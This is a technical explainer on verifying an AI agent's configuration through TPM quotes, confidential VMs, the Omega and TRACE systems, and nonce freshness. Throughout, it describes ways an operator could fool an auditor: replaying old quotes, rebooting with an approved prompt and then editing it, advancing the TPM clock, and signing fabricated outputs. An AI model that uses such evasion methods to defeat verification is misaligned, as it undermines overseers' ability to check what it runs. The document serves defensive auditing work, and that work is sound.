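A quote can involve two different hash functions. The PCR bank determines the function that the TPM uses to extend its registers. According to the Trusted Computing Group's errata, the signature scheme determines the function for pcrDigest. If the clinic's AK signs with SHA-384, the TPM hashes the nine 32-byte values into a 48-byte digest. A verifier that recomputes the digest with the bank's SHA-256 will report a mismatch for a valid quote.

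The verifier also has to compare pcrSelect with what the auditor asked for. The clinic's software sends the request to the TPM, so it could request a quote of PCRs 0 to 7 and leave out PCR 14. The signature, nonce and digest would all be correct, but the quote would contain no information about the agent. A TPM can also drop registers from the selection if the requested bank is switched off, then sign a digest of the remaining registers, even if there are none.

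### The clinic's quote, byte by byte

The table shows the quote for a 32-byte nonce, one SHA-256 bank and an AK that uses SHA-256 for both its name and its signatures. Byte numbers start at 0. Variable-length fields begin with a two-byte length, and the TPM writes each number with its most significant byte first.

| Bytes | Field | Length | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | magic | 4 | ff 54 43 47 |
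| 4–5 | type | 2 | 80 18 |
| 6–41 | qualifiedSigner | 36 | 00 22 (length 34), 00 0b (SHA-256), 32-byte hash |
| 42–75 | extraData | 34 | 00 20 (length 32), **the nonce in bytes 44–75** |
| 76–92 | clockInfo | 17 | clock (8), resetCount (4), restartCount (4), safe (1) |
| 93–100 | firmwareVersion | 8 | number set by the TPM's maker |
| 101–110 | pcrSelect | 10 | 00 00 00 01 (one bank), 00 0b (SHA-256), 03 (three bytes follow), ff 40 00 |
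| 111–144 | pcrDigest | 34 | 00 20 (length 32), 32-byte digest |

The statement is 4 + 2 + 36 + 34 + 17 + 8 + 10 + 34 = 145 bytes long. The signature is separate and often longer. For example, a 2048-bit RSA key produces a 256-byte signature.

The three selection bytes have one bit for each register, starting with the lowest bit of each byte. The first byte, ff, has all eight bits set, so it selects PCRs 0 to 7. The second byte covers PCRs 8 to 15. PCR 14 is the seventh of these, so its bit has the value 64, or 40 in hexadecimal. The third byte is 00, so it selects none of PCRs 16 to 23.

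If the clinic starts its launcher from a unified kernel image, the auditor should add PCRs 11 and 12, which cover that image and its start-up options. The second byte then changes from 40 to 58, but the quote stays 145 bytes long.

A verifier should follow the length fields instead of looking for the nonce at byte 44. If the AK's name uses SHA-384, qualifiedSigner grows by 16 bytes and the nonce begins at byte 60. The selection can also grow, because the PC specification sets no maximum number of registers, according to a Go library's documentation on pkg.go.dev. The quote from broken-by-design.fr has a nonce of eight bytes instead of 32, so by the same arithmetic it is 121 bytes long if its selection takes three bytes.

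### Reset counts in the billions

The TPM may add a secret number to the resetCount in a quote to protect privacy, so a verifier may receive a resetCount of 3,141,592,677 from a server that has restarted only a few dozen times.

A TPM sorts its keys into hierarchies, which are groups under separate control. The platform hierarchy is for the machine's firmware, the endorsement hierarchy holds keys tied to the TPM's identity, and the storage hierarchy is for the machine's owner. If quotes signed by two keys showed the same unusual reset count and firmware version, an observer could guess that both keys were in the same TPM. The TPM therefore disguises these values when the signing key is outside the platform and endorsement hierarchies.

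Trusted Computing Group's 2014 reference code derives 128 bits from the AK's qualified name and a secret inside the TPM. The TPM adds 64 of these bits to firmwareVersion, 32 to resetCount and 32 to restartCount. Each sum wraps around if it overflows its field. A comment in the code mentions disguising the clock, but the code leaves clock and safe unchanged.

The calculation uses neither the nonce nor the time, so one key should get the same offsets in every quote. For an offset c, the reported count is

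reported resetCount = (true resetCount + c) mod 2³²

and c cancels out when the auditor subtracts one quote's value from another's. If March's quote reports 3,141,592,677 and April's reports 3,141,592,679, the TPM went through two resets in between. The subtraction also has to wrap around at 2³², in case the reported value passed the maximum. The same method shows whether the firmware version changed, but not which version the TPM runs.

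This conclusion comes from the reference code, and the maker of the clinic's TPM may have written its own code. The auditor can test the conclusion by requesting a quote, having the clinic restart the server once, and requesting another quote with the same AK. The reported resetCount should go up by one. The auditor can't compare resetCount values from different AKs, because each AK has its own offset.

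It is simpler to create the AK in the endorsement hierarchy, where the values are readable. The auditor can confirm the hierarchy from the qualified name, because its calculation starts with the hierarchy's number. The AK in the quote from broken-by-design.fr was probably in the endorsement or platform hierarchy, because adding random numbers would be unlikely to produce a resetCount of 24 and a firmware version that resembles a date.

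### Quotes with an empty extraData field

TPM 2.0 also allows anonymous signatures through a scheme called ECDAA, which lets a verifier confirm that a genuine TPM signed a statement without learning which one. In a quote signed this way, qualifiedSigner is empty, and so is extraData, even if the caller supplied a nonce.

The nonce has moved into the signature. Let A be the bytes of the attestation structure and n the nonce. With an ordinary scheme, A includes n, and the TPM signs H(A). With an anonymous scheme, the reference code leaves n out of A and signs

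H(n || H(A))

The verifier has to put its own copy of the nonce into this formula and check the signature against the result. If the clinic sends an old quote, the calculation gives a different hash and the signature check fails. The protection is as good as before, but code that only looks for the nonce in extraData will not find it.

A verifier still needs to check the nonce when extraData is empty. If the nonce itself is empty, the reference code's formula for anonymous signatures reduces to H(A), the same as for an ordinary signature. A verifier that accepted such a signature would also accept the same quote if someone replayed it later.

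The clinic does not need anonymity, since the auditor wants to know exactly which server answered. The verifier can therefore reject anonymous signing schemes and require a non-empty extraData field. This should cause few problems in practice. The Trusted Computing Group made the anonymous scheme ECDAA optional for PC TPMs in version 1.05 of its PC specification, so many machines may not offer it.

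### Specification versions and post-quantum keys

Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library* page lists version 185, from March 2026, as the latest specification. Earlier versions include version 184 from March 2025, revision 1.83 from March 2024 and revision 1.59 from November 2019. The international standard, ISO/IEC 11889, dates from 2015. A server bought a few years ago may well contain a TPM built to revision 1.59, for which Trusted Computing Group was still publishing corrections in August 2026. The auditor should check which version the clinic's TPM implements before relying on any detail that differs between versions.

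The older TPM 1.2 quote contains a SHA-1 digest of the selected registers and exactly 20 bytes from the caller, but no clock, counts or firmware version. A verifier needs separate code for it, and researchers have produced SHA-1 collisions, so it is a poor choice for a new check.

Version 185 adds two algorithms designed to resist quantum computers, which could one day break the RSA and elliptic-curve signatures that current AKs use. Trusted Computing Group announced the additions in March 2026, and NIST, the American standards institute, has standardised both algorithms. An AK can sign quotes with ML-DSA, and an EK can use ML-KEM to exchange secret keys.

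The auditor checks each quote within seconds or minutes of sending the nonce, so a quantum computer built in 2040 could not help the clinic deceive the auditor today. But if the auditor keeps quotes as evidence for a court case many years later, the other side could argue that someone had since broken the key and forged them. The auditor could counter that argument if the quotes were signed with an ML-DSA key, or if a trusted record made at the time showed when each quote arrived.

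ML-DSA signatures take between 2,420 and 4,627 bytes, depending on the security level, so the signature on a 145-byte statement would be at least sixteen times the statement's size. ML-DSA also signs the whole message, where older schemes sign a hash of it, and version 185 adds commands for signing and verifying messages of any length. Under the older rule, pcrDigest uses the signature scheme's hash function, so that rule may not work for ML-DSA. Anyone writing a verifier for ML-DSA quotes should check the rule in version 185 instead of copying it from existing code.

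Support will take time to reach ordinary servers. wolfSSL has implemented the new commands in a firmware TPM, which runs as software on a processor. wolfSSL's *Full Release Overview* lists eight of these commands and a second form of ML-DSA that signs a precomputed hash. Joe Pennisi, president of the Trusted Computing Group, expects the industry's full migration to take some time. For now, the clinic's AK will almost certainly use RSA or elliptic curves.

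## How other signed evidence compares with a TPM 2.0 quote

If the clinic moves its agent to a rented cloud server, any physical TPM in that server belongs to the cloud provider and records the provider's software, so the clinic needs another source of evidence. One option is a virtual TPM (vTPM), a program that behaves like a TPM. Another is a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine and for which it can issue signed evidence.

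For an agent, the TEE is usually a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts so that the cloud provider's software cannot read it. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. In Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, the hypervisor (the software that runs and separates virtual machines) instead isolates a small virtual machine that has no disk or network connection of its own.

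### The formats side by side

| Evidence | Who signs | Where the nonce goes | Registers | Can software extend them after launch? | Reset counters | What the reviewer must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPM 2.0 quote | An AK in the TPM | extraData, up to 34, 50 or 66 bytes | At least 24 PCRs | Yes | Yes | The TPM's maker and the code that starts the measuring |
| vTPM quote | An AK in the vTPM | The same field | The same PCRs | Yes | Yes, kept by the vTPM's software | Whoever runs the vTPM, or the TEE that contains it |
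| Intel TDX quote | An Intel quoting enclave on the same machine | REPORTDATA, 64 bytes | One launch measurement (MRTD) and four runtime registers (RTMRs) | The RTMRs only | No | Intel's processor, TDX module and quoting enclave |
| AMD SEV-SNP report | The AMD Secure Processor | REPORT_DATA, 64 bytes | One launch measurement | No | No, but it has an identifier that changes at each launch | AMD's processor and firmware |
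| AWS Nitro attestation document | The Nitro system, with a certificate from AWS | nonce, up to 512 bytes | Up to 32 PCRs | Those that AWS leaves free, until software locks them | No, but it has a timestamp | AWS |

The nonce serves the same purpose in every row, but TDX and SEV-SNP have a single 64-byte field for everything the caller wants signed. If the clinic also wants the statement to cover a public key, its software has to hash the key and the nonce together, and the auditor has to know how they were combined.

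The missing reset counters matter when the auditor compares evidence from two dates. Two quotes from one TPM show whether the machine restarted in between. With TDX, the clinic could run an edited prompt for two weeks, restart with the approved one and answer the next request, and the signed evidence would not show the restart. SEV-SNP reports would show it, because AMD's firmware gives each virtual machine a new identifier, REPORT_ID, at launch and includes it in every report. If the identifiers differ, the clinic relaunched the machine at least once, but the auditor cannot tell how many times.

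A confidential virtual machine protects the agent from the cloud provider but not from the clinic's own administrator, who may have a login inside it. The approved image therefore has to restrict logins, as it would on an ordinary server. Siddique (2026) points out in *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* that the TEE.fail attack, which requires physical access, extracted attestation keys from fully patched TDX and SEV-SNP systems using a device on the memory connection that costs less than $1,000. With such a key, an attacker could sign any measurement together with any nonce. The risk is small if the server is in a large provider's data centre, but serious if the clinic keeps it in its own basement.

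### A prompt that loads after launch

AMD's firmware calculates the measurement in an SEV-SNP report while it loads the virtual machine's initial memory. The measurement covers the virtual firmware and, in some set-ups, the kernel, the initrd and the start-up options. It does not cover a system prompt that the agent reads from disk after launch. If the clinic deleted the opioid rule from that prompt, a report with the auditor's fresh nonce would still contain the same launch measurement. MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026) separates evidence into layers for platform, image and runtime state, which helps show what a launch measurement leaves out.

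The simplest remedy is to put the prompt and tool list in the image. They can go in a measured initrd, or on a dm-verity disk whose root hash is among the measured start-up options. Any edit then changes the launch measurement, but also requires a new image and a restart. This approach suits Nitro Enclaves because the image file contains everything the enclave starts with.

The clinic can avoid rebuilding the image by putting the hash of its configuration in a field filled in by whoever launches the virtual machine. This field is HOST_DATA (32 bytes) on SEV-SNP and MRCONFIGID (48 bytes) on TDX. The measured image loads only files that match the hash. The auditor checks both the image's measurement and the field, because the hash has no effect unless the image enforces it.

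Software can also place a configuration digest in the caller's field next to the nonce, for example by requesting a report over H(n || R₃), where n is the nonce and R₃ is the approved value from the clinic's register. The processor signs these bytes without checking them, so any program that can request reports can request one with the approved digest. The auditor has to know from the launch measurement that only the launcher can make such requests.

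An extendable register is better because software cannot undo what it has recorded there. On TDX, the firmware and boot chain use the first three RTMRs, and the fourth is normally free for applications. The launcher can extend m, p and t into it as it did into PCR 14. The formula for R₃ stays the same, but H is now SHA-384, so the auditor must recalculate the value. In a Nitro Enclave, the launcher can extend a free PCR and must then lock it, because the attestation document lists only locked registers. SEV-SNP has no extendable register, so a vTPM has to supply one.

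### A vTPM inside the protected virtual machine

A vTPM's quote has the same fields as the quote from the clinic's old server, so the auditor can keep the same verifier code. In an ordinary cloud virtual machine, however, the provider runs the vTPM outside the machine that the clinic rents. The clinic's administrator can't reach the keys, but the provider could use them to forge a quote. This may be good enough for an auditor who doubts the clinic but trusts the provider.

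An auditor who wants to exclude the provider as well needs a vTPM that runs inside the confidential virtual machine, in a part that the operating system cannot reach. The check then has two linked pieces of evidence:

1. The processor measures the vTPM's code as part of the launch.
2. The vTPM creates an AK and obtains a hardware report that contains a hash of the AK's public half.
3. The boot software and the launcher extend their measurements into the vTPM's PCRs.
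4. The auditor sends a nonce, and the vTPM returns a quote that contains it.
5. The auditor checks the hardware report and the vTPM's launch measurement, confirms that the report names this AK, and then checks the quote.

The hardware report can date from start-up if the vTPM creates a new AK at every start-up and never saves it. A report from an earlier start-up would then name a key that no longer exists, so nobody could use that key to sign a fresh quote. If the AK survives restarts, the auditor should also ask for a new hardware report that includes a nonce, because the old report does not show which code holds the key now.

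An AMD SEV-SNP virtual machine has four privilege levels, called VMPLs, with 0 the most privileged. An administrator at a less privileged level can also request a hardware report and include the hash of a key they made themselves. But each report shows a privilege level, and a program can't request a report with a more privileged level than its own. If the vTPM runs at level 0, the auditor must therefore reject reports that show any other level.

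### What GPU evidence adds

Large models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), and their weights are stored in GPU memory, which the CPU's encryption does not cover. The hypervisor can read the memory of an ordinary GPU. A confidential GPU such as NVIDIA's H100 blocks this access and signs its own report, which includes a 32-byte nonce.

The GPU's report identifies the device, its firmware and whether its confidential mode is on. It does not contain a hash of the weights, so the launcher still has to measure the weight files in the virtual machine and then send them to the GPU over an encrypted channel. The GPU's evidence shows the auditor that the weights went to a genuine device that shields them from the host. On its own, it cannot show that the clinic's agent uses that GPU, because a genuine report from another GPU would pass the same checks. The virtual machine's evidence therefore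 has to include the GPU's report or a hash of it.

### Omega and its two nonces

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that combines these parts. Omega runs many agents inside one SEV-SNP virtual machine and uses an H100 for the models. A small program called the trusted monitor runs at VMPL 0 and contains the vTPM. The platform software and the orchestrator, which starts agents and enforces their policies, run at VMPL 1. The agents and the model service run at VMPL 2.

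The processor measures the monitor, and the monitor's vTPM then records the virtual firmware and the platform's kernel as they load. Start-up continues only if both match reference values stored inside the monitor. Omega later measures the agent's code, the model, any adapters and the agent provider's policy, and then each user's input, policy and result. The application's code names the tools an agent may call, so measuring that code covers the clinic's tool list but not the programs on the tools' servers.

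A user supplies a nonce in two separate exchanges. The first establishes that the platform is genuine:

1. The user sends a nonce to Omega's attestation service.
2. The service creates a key pair for a Diffie-Hellman exchange, a method by which two parties agree on a secret over an open connection.
3. It obtains an SEV-SNP report over the nonce, the hash of the GPU's report and the hash of its public key.
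4. It returns this report with the GPU's report, the public key and the vTPM's measurements.
5. The user checks them and completes the key exchange, and the resulting secret encrypts all later requests.

The report's field holds only 64 bytes, which is too small for three 32-byte values, so an implementation has to combine them by hashing. Omega obtains the GPU's report during start-up, before the user's nonce exists. The nonce therefore shows only that the virtual machine's report is recent, and the user relies on the platform software to have kept the same GPU connection since start-up. The signed items also don't include the vTPM's measurements. These are linked to the hardware report mainly through the monitor, because the processor measures the monitor and the monitor does not start anything that fails the monitor's comparison.

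The second exchange happens with each request. The user sends a policy and another nonce, and Omega runs the agent and returns what Bodea and colleagues call a differential report. The report combines new measurements of the input, the user's policy and the result with stored measurements of the model, adapters and agent policy, so Omega does not hash the model again.

Unlike a TPM quote, the report links a configuration to a particular answer, but it covers only that answer. A report on the clinic auditor's own test request does not show which configuration handled a patient's request an hour earlier, so the auditor would also need the report from that request.

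Bodea and colleagues averaged the time for each measurement over 100 runs. Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds. The input and output added about 0.2 seconds. Attestation would take roughly 26 seconds for a first request with nothing stored, and later requests could avoid most of that time.

Omega was also tested on web tasks from the WebArena benchmark, measured by average time per agent turn. It was 5 to 20 percent faster than a design with a separate confidential virtual machine for each agent, 7 percent slower than ordinary virtual machines, and 36 percent slower than containers. These figures leave out the time for calculating measurements.

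The prototype lacked the VMPL isolation meant to protect the vTPM from the rest of the system, and the tests ran without the measured start-up. Bodea and colleagues timed a switch between privilege levels at about 0.01 milliseconds and estimated that the isolation would add at most 0.03 percent to a task's running time. That estimate is reasonable, but the tests could not show whether the isolation would hold up against an attacker.

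The protocol itself has better support. Bodea and colleagues modelled it in the Tamarin Prover, a program that searches for attacks on security protocols, with an attacker who can read, change and drop every network message. Tamarin proved that if a user accepts a differential report, a genuine Omega instance in the requested configuration computed the result. The proof assumes that the hardware reports work correctly and that the connection to the registry of approved components is secure. It also models the two exchanges separately.

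### TRACE and its issue time

Omega's reports go to a user who is waiting for an answer, whereas TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is a format for records that an organisation can give an auditor afterwards. OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. In August 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that it would take over the specification's governance.

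AgenTrust's *TRACE v0.1* describes each record as a single signed Entity Attestation Token (EAT), an IETF format for statements about a device or its software. Other standards supply the contents of several fields:

| Part of the record | Contents | Related standard |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The agent's identity | SPIFFE |
| Model | Provider, name, version and a hash of the weights | SPDX or CycloneDX |
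| Runtime | The hardware platform and its measurement | RATS and EAT |
| Policy | A hash of the rules, their version and whether the system enforces them | None listed |
| Data class | How sensitive the data are | None listed |
| Tool transcript | A hash of the tool calls and their number | MCP and A2A |
| Build provenance | Who built the software | SLSA |
| Appraisal | A verifier's verdict | EAR |
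| Transparency | A link to an append-only public register | SCITT |

The example record has no field for the system prompt or the decoding settings. If the clinic deleted its opioid rule, the record would reflect the change only if the runtime measurement covered the prompt. The example also gives a weights hash for a hosted Anthropic model. A customer could not have calculated that hash, so a reader should ask who supplied it before relying on it.

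TRACE v0.1, as AgenTrust presents it, is a signed record that anyone can check later without contacting the issuer. The example record contains an issue time but no nonce. EAT defines an optional nonce field, so a record could include one, but AgenTrust's description of the format does not mention requiring it. A reviewer who wants an answer to a fresh challenge has to require a record that contains their nonce.

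AgenTrust's *cMCP (Confidential MCP)* (2026) documents the reference implementation, a gateway through which an agent sends its tool calls. At start-up, the gateway measures its own code, policy and settings. It puts the digest in the 64-byte field on TDX and SEV-SNP, or extends it into an NV index with a TPM. The gateway attests again whenever someone reloads the policy. Its verification command has an option for a record's maximum age but not for a nonce. The gateway's default freshness window is 24 hours.

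A 24-hour limit still allows a replay. The clinic could load a laxer policy at noon and show the auditor the morning's record that evening. The new policy would produce new evidence, but the clinic would not have to hand it over. A public register would not solve this, because an entry proves only that the record existed by the time of the entry, and the auditor needs to know that the record is new.

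Siddique, who leads TRACE at OPAQUE, writes that a TRACE record currently covers the gateway: which tools the agent called, what the policy decided and which policy the gateway had loaded. The record does not cover the tool's own server, and by default the gateway produces one record per session, not one per call. Aaron Fulkerson, the chief executive of OPAQUE (2026), makes a broader claim, that TRACE lets users "prove what they actually did", where "they" means models and agents. The project has checked its TDX and SEV-SNP verifiers against evidence from real hardware, but not yet the TPM path.

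OPAQUE also cites 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but automated builds download packages repeatedly, so this figure is a poor measure of how many organisations use TRACE. The host of the technical work is also unsettled. The first announcements named the Coalition for Secure AI, but Infosecurity Magazine (2026) later reported that the Linux Foundation and OPAQUE had removed all mention of the coalition from their statements.

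### Registers that exist only in software

A programmer can write a "TPM-style" register in a few lines of code. The program keeps a 32-byte variable, updates it with the extend formula and signs the result together with the reviewer's nonce. It can produce the same 145 bytes as the clinic's quote.

But the clinic's administrator can read the signing key from the program's memory or from a file, and use it to sign R₃ with today's nonce no matter which prompt the agent is running. The nonce still prevents an outsider from replaying an old answer, but it doesn't stop the operator from signing a new false answer for every nonce.

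Microsoft's *RFC 9334 RATS Architecture Alignment*, part of the documentation for a toolkit that lets agents check one another, describes a handshake that uses nonces but leaves the statements vouching for an agent unsigned. A fresh nonce in this handshake shows that someone with the agent's key answered just now, but not what software they were running.

Signed logs have the same weakness. *Hardware-attested MCP runtime*, an earlier description of the TRACE gateway, notes that anyone who holds a software signing key can rebuild a valid audit chain after the fact. That version automatically switched to software mode if it found no suitable hardware. The later version does not start without hardware unless the user turns on a development mode, and AgenTrust states that records from this mode are signed but have no hardware proof.

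An emulated TPM, such as the one in Sokolov's tests, has the complete TPM command set but is software controlled by whoever runs it. It works well for testing a verifier because its quotes have the right format and are free to produce. The auditor cannot tell such a quote from a hardware TPM's by its fields, only by the AK's certification, which has to lead back to a TPM maker, a cloud provider or a TEE that the auditor has decided to trust.

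## Issuing the nonce and binding it to the quote

A TPM quote has no calendar date, but the auditor can use the nonce and their own clock to establish when the TPM signed it.

### The interval argument

Let t₀ be the moment when the auditor's verifier generates the nonce n, and t₁ the moment when the clinic's quote arrives.

1. Nobody could know n before t₀, so nobody could have passed it to the TPM.
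2. The quote contains n under the AK's signature, so the TPM had n when it signed. It therefore signed after t₀.
3. The quote arrived at t₁, so the TPM signed before t₁.
4. The TPM reads the registers during the same command that takes in n. The registers therefore held the quoted values at some moment between t₀ and t₁.

If the auditor sends the nonce at 10:00:00 and the quote arrives at 10:00:02, PCR 14 held R₃ at some moment in those two seconds, even if the clinic's clock is wrong. In the RATS architecture, described by Birkholz and colleagues, the verifier subtracts the time it sent the nonce from the time it appraises the evidence, and the difference must be below a threshold set in the verifier's policy.

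The clinic chooses when to take the quote between the nonce's arrival and the auditor's deadline. It can request any number of quotes over the nonce and send whichever one it prefers. If the auditor allows six hours, the clinic has time to restart the server with the approved prompt, take a quote and restart again with the edited prompt. If the limit is ten seconds and a restart takes two minutes, the clinic can do this only if it began restarting before the nonce arrived. Some virtual machines restart in seconds, so the auditor should time a restart of the actual machine before setting the limit.

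The argument has four premises.

| Premise | What follows if it is false |
|---|---|
| Nobody could predict n before t₀ | The clinic may have taken the quote earlier, so the interval begins when somebody could first have guessed n |
| The auditor uses n only once | A quote from the first use passes again, so the interval begins at the first use |
| The verifier compares n with the value in the quote | The interval has no beginning, and any matching quote that the AK ever signed will pass |
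| Nobody has extracted the AK | Somebody signed the statement between t₀ and t₁, but the registers may never have held the values in it |

The third premise is easy to overlook because a verifier that ignores the nonce still accepts every honest answer.

### Generating and storing the nonce

If the auditor used a four-digit nonce and the clinic's TPM took half a second to produce a quote, the clinic could collect quotes for all 10,000 possible nonces in about 83 minutes while the approved configuration was running. The quotes and signatures would fill about four megabytes. The clinic could then edit the prompt and answer every later request with a stored quote.

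Keylime, an open-source system that uses TPM quotes to check servers, specifies a nonce of 20 random letters and digits. Each character has 62 possible values, so the nonce has 62²⁰ possible values, or about 119 bits. A nonce of 32 random bytes has 256 bits. *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Certificate Management Protocols* (Tschofenig, Brockhaus and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for machines that send attestation evidence when they request a certificate, sets a minimum of 64 bits. Collecting a quote for every 64-bit value would take about 290 billion years at half a second each.

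These figures assume that every value is equally likely. The example nonce in Keylime's documentation, 1234567890ABCDEFHIJK, has the right length but no randomness. A less obvious mistake is to seed an ordinary random-number generator with the time of day in seconds. An operator who knew the program would then have only 86,400 possible nonces to prepare for each day, and could collect quotes for all of them in 12 hours. The verifier should generate the nonce with the operating system's cryptographically secure generator.

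A 32-byte nonce written as hexadecimal text has 64 characters, which is too long for extraData unless the TPM supports SHA-512. If the auditor sends the nonce as text, the clinic's software has to convert it back to bytes before calling the TPM.

The verifier then handles each nonce as follows:

1. It generates 32 random bytes.
2. It stores them in a record for this session, along with the AK it expects, the PCRs it is asking for, the time and an expiry time.
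3. It sends the nonce and the PCR selection to the clinic.
4. When an answer arrives, it looks up the session, marks the nonce as used and only then starts checking.
5. If the nonce expires first, it records that the clinic did not answer in time and rejects any later answer.

The auditor needs the session record when checking several servers at once, because a verifier that accepted any outstanding nonce from any approved AK would let the clinic answer a question about its second server with a quote from its first. The verifier marks the nonce as used before checking the answer, so two copies that arrive together cannot both pass. If a quote request fails, the clinic can retry it with the same nonce because it has not yet sent an answer.

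Stored nonces also take up memory. Tschofenig and colleagues warn that an attacker could request many nonces and never use them, and recommend short lifetimes, a cap on outstanding nonces and limits on how often anyone can request one. The risk is serious for a public certificate service but smaller for an auditor who starts each exchange and so controls how many nonces exist.

### Why the reviewer must choose the nonce

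If the clinic chose the nonce, it could produce the quote days in advance, and the auditor would have no t₀ to start the interval from. A nonce calculated from the date or a request number has the same weakness because the clinic can predict it. The clinic may add its own random bytes if the TPM signs a hash of both parts, since the auditor's part still makes the hash unpredictable.

According to *Reference Interaction Models for Remote Attestation Procedures* (Birkholz, Eckel and colleagues, 2026), the verifier usually generates the nonce, but another trusted party, such as the relying party, may do so. The choice matters if the auditor hires a separate company to run the verifier. The auditor can generate n, send it to the clinic, and forward n and the clinic's answer to the company, or the company can generate n and the auditor can pass it to the clinic. In both cases, the TPM must receive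 either n itself or a value calculated from n in a way the verifier can repeat. If the company substituted a nonce of its own, the auditor would have only the company's word that the quote was recent.

Tschofenig and colleagues describe another option, in which the company copies the nonce from the evidence into its result and the auditor compares it with the original. This would catch a verifier that failed to make the comparison, but not one that misreported the nonce it found.

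Sometimes the company gives its result to the clinic, which shows it to the auditor. The result could be old, so the auditor needs to send a second nonce. The company can't include this nonce in the result because it has already signed the result. In an example from the RATS architecture, the attesting machine returns the second nonce alongside the result and can sign the nonce with a key that the result attests to.

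### A fresh reply is not always fresh evidence

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which has a handshake that lets agents check one another, handles nonces properly but uses them in a signed agent reply rather than a TPM quote. In a decision record from July 2025, Microsoft added an optional 16-byte freshness nonce to the toolkit's existing challenge. The answering agent includes the nonce in a reply signed with its key, and the checking side rejects a mismatch before verifying the signature. When the caller requests freshness, the toolkit also bypasses its stored results, so the caller cannot receive an old one.

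The first three steps of the interval argument apply to this reply, but the fourth does not, because nothing reads a register. Microsoft's table of RATS terms lists the signed reply as "Evidence" and the toolkit's policy rules, required capabilities and trust thresholds as reference values. The record does not mention a TPM quote or any measurement of the agent's software, so the agent would still pass if the clinic deleted the opioid rule. The reply would have to include a quote over the nonce to provide fresh evidence about the configuration.

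Encrypted connections also begin with new random values from both sides. Birkholz and Eckel's draft distinguishes these values from attestation nonces because the values are unrelated to the freshness of evidence.

A fresh nonce guarantees only that the TPM quote's signature is new. The measurements may be weeks old. Birkholz and colleagues allow a nonce to trigger new measurements, or to reach the machine before a restart and appear in the evidence collected afterwards. To get new measurements, the auditor could request one quote, ask the clinic to restart the server, and then request a second quote with a new nonce. If resetCount is higher in the second quote, the launcher must have measured the files again since the first.

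### Adding an output or a connection key

A quote over n alone describes the machine but does not refer to anything the agent wrote. Suppose the auditor sends a test prescription with the nonce, and the agent replies with an output o. The clinic's software can request a quote with the qualifying data

q = H(n || H(o))

With SHA-256, q is 32 bytes. Joining n and H(o) without the outer hash would take 64 bytes, which only a TPM that supports SHA-512 can accept. The auditor receives o with the quote, calculates q from o and the stored n, and compares it with extraData. Nobody could calculate q before t₀, so the interval argument still holds.

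Tschofenig and colleagues set three conditions for any such calculation. It must give the same result for the same inputs, keep enough of the nonce's randomness, and be repeatable by the verifier. The formula meets all three if the verifier is set up to use it. A verifier that checks extraData for n itself will reject the quote.

Sokolov tried this method on an emulated TPM, with a made-up record as the output. The tpm2-tools checking command rejected both a forged output presented with a valid quote and an old quote presented under a new nonce. Sokolov does not present the method as new, and notes that Intel's SGX, an earlier TEE, has a field for the same purpose.

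But the TPM signs q without checking where the output came from. If the clinic's administrator can use the AK, they can write an answer by hand, hash it with n and obtain a valid quote even if the approved agent produced nothing. The test therefore shows only that the clinic could not replace the output after taking the quote. To show that the agent wrote it, the approved system must also allow only the agent's runtime to use the AK.

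The qualifying data can also include the public key k of the encrypted connection:

q = H(n || H(k))

This helps if the clinic has one server for inspection and another for patients, and the patient server forwards the auditor's requests to the inspection server. Suppose the approved software creates k itself, never reveals the private half and controls all use of the AK. A quote from the inspection server will then contain that server's key, and the auditor will see that it differs from the key on the connection. To cover both the output and the key, the software can hash n, H(o) and H(k) together in an agreed order.

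### Extending the output's hash into a register

The other way to bind data to a quote is to extend the data's hash into a PCR that the quote covers. Keylime does this with the public key of the program that answers its requests, extending the key's digest into PCR 16. The clinic could do the same with the agent's outputs. If the PCR holds r, it changes to H(r || H(o)) after one output o, and extraData contains only the nonce n.

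An ordinary verifier can then compare the nonce without any information about the output. Each quote also covers all earlier outputs since the last restart. If the agent handles 200 refill requests in a day, one quote that evening covers them all, and the clinic cannot remove one from the log without causing a mismatch. Binding each output through the qualifying data would take 200 quotes, and the auditor would not notice if the clinic withheld one of them.

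However, the auditor now needs the complete log, which needs a lock like the launcher's. The outputs also need a register other than PCR 14, because each refill would otherwise change PCR 14, which the auditor expects to hold R₃. PCR 16 is unsuitable because the clinic could reset it. Qualifying data is simpler for a single test request, but a register is better for recording the day's work.

### Timestamps and epoch identifiers

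Nonces are one of three ways to establish freshness in the RATS architecture. The others are signed timestamps and epoch identifiers (values that a distributor sends to everyone at intervals).

| | Nonce | Timestamp | Epoch identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message needed before the evidence | A request from each reviewer | None | One broadcast to everybody |
| Clocks | The verifier's only | Trustworthy, synchronised clocks on both sides | The distributor's only |
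| What the verifier stores | Every outstanding nonce | No record for each request | The most recent identifiers |
| Many reviewers | Normally one quote for each | One piece of evidence for all | One quote per epoch for all |
| Earliest possible signing time | When the verifier generated the nonce | The stated time, allowing for clock error | When the distributor issued the identifier |

Birkholz and colleagues suggest combining nonces with timestamps for machines whose clocks are tamper-proof but not synchronised. One nonce exchange establishes the difference between the two clocks, and later evidence needs only timestamps. This works poorly against the clinic's administrator, who can move the TPM's clock forward. On Monday, the administrator could advance it by three days, take a quote of the approved configuration and then edit the prompt. On Thursday, the saved quote would look new. The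 next nonce exchange would reveal the jump, but only after the auditor had accepted the old quote.

With epoch identifiers, one quote can satisfy every reviewer who trusts the distributor. *Epoch Markers*, a draft standard (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026), defines formats for these identifiers and calls the distributor the Epoch Bell. A marker can go in extraData like a nonce, but anyone may reuse it. Suppose the Bell issues a marker every ten minutes, and the verifier accepts the current and the previous one. The clinic can take a quote just after a marker arrives, edit the prompt and still pass with it nearly twenty minutes later. Shorter epochs reduce this risk but may exclude machines on slow connections.

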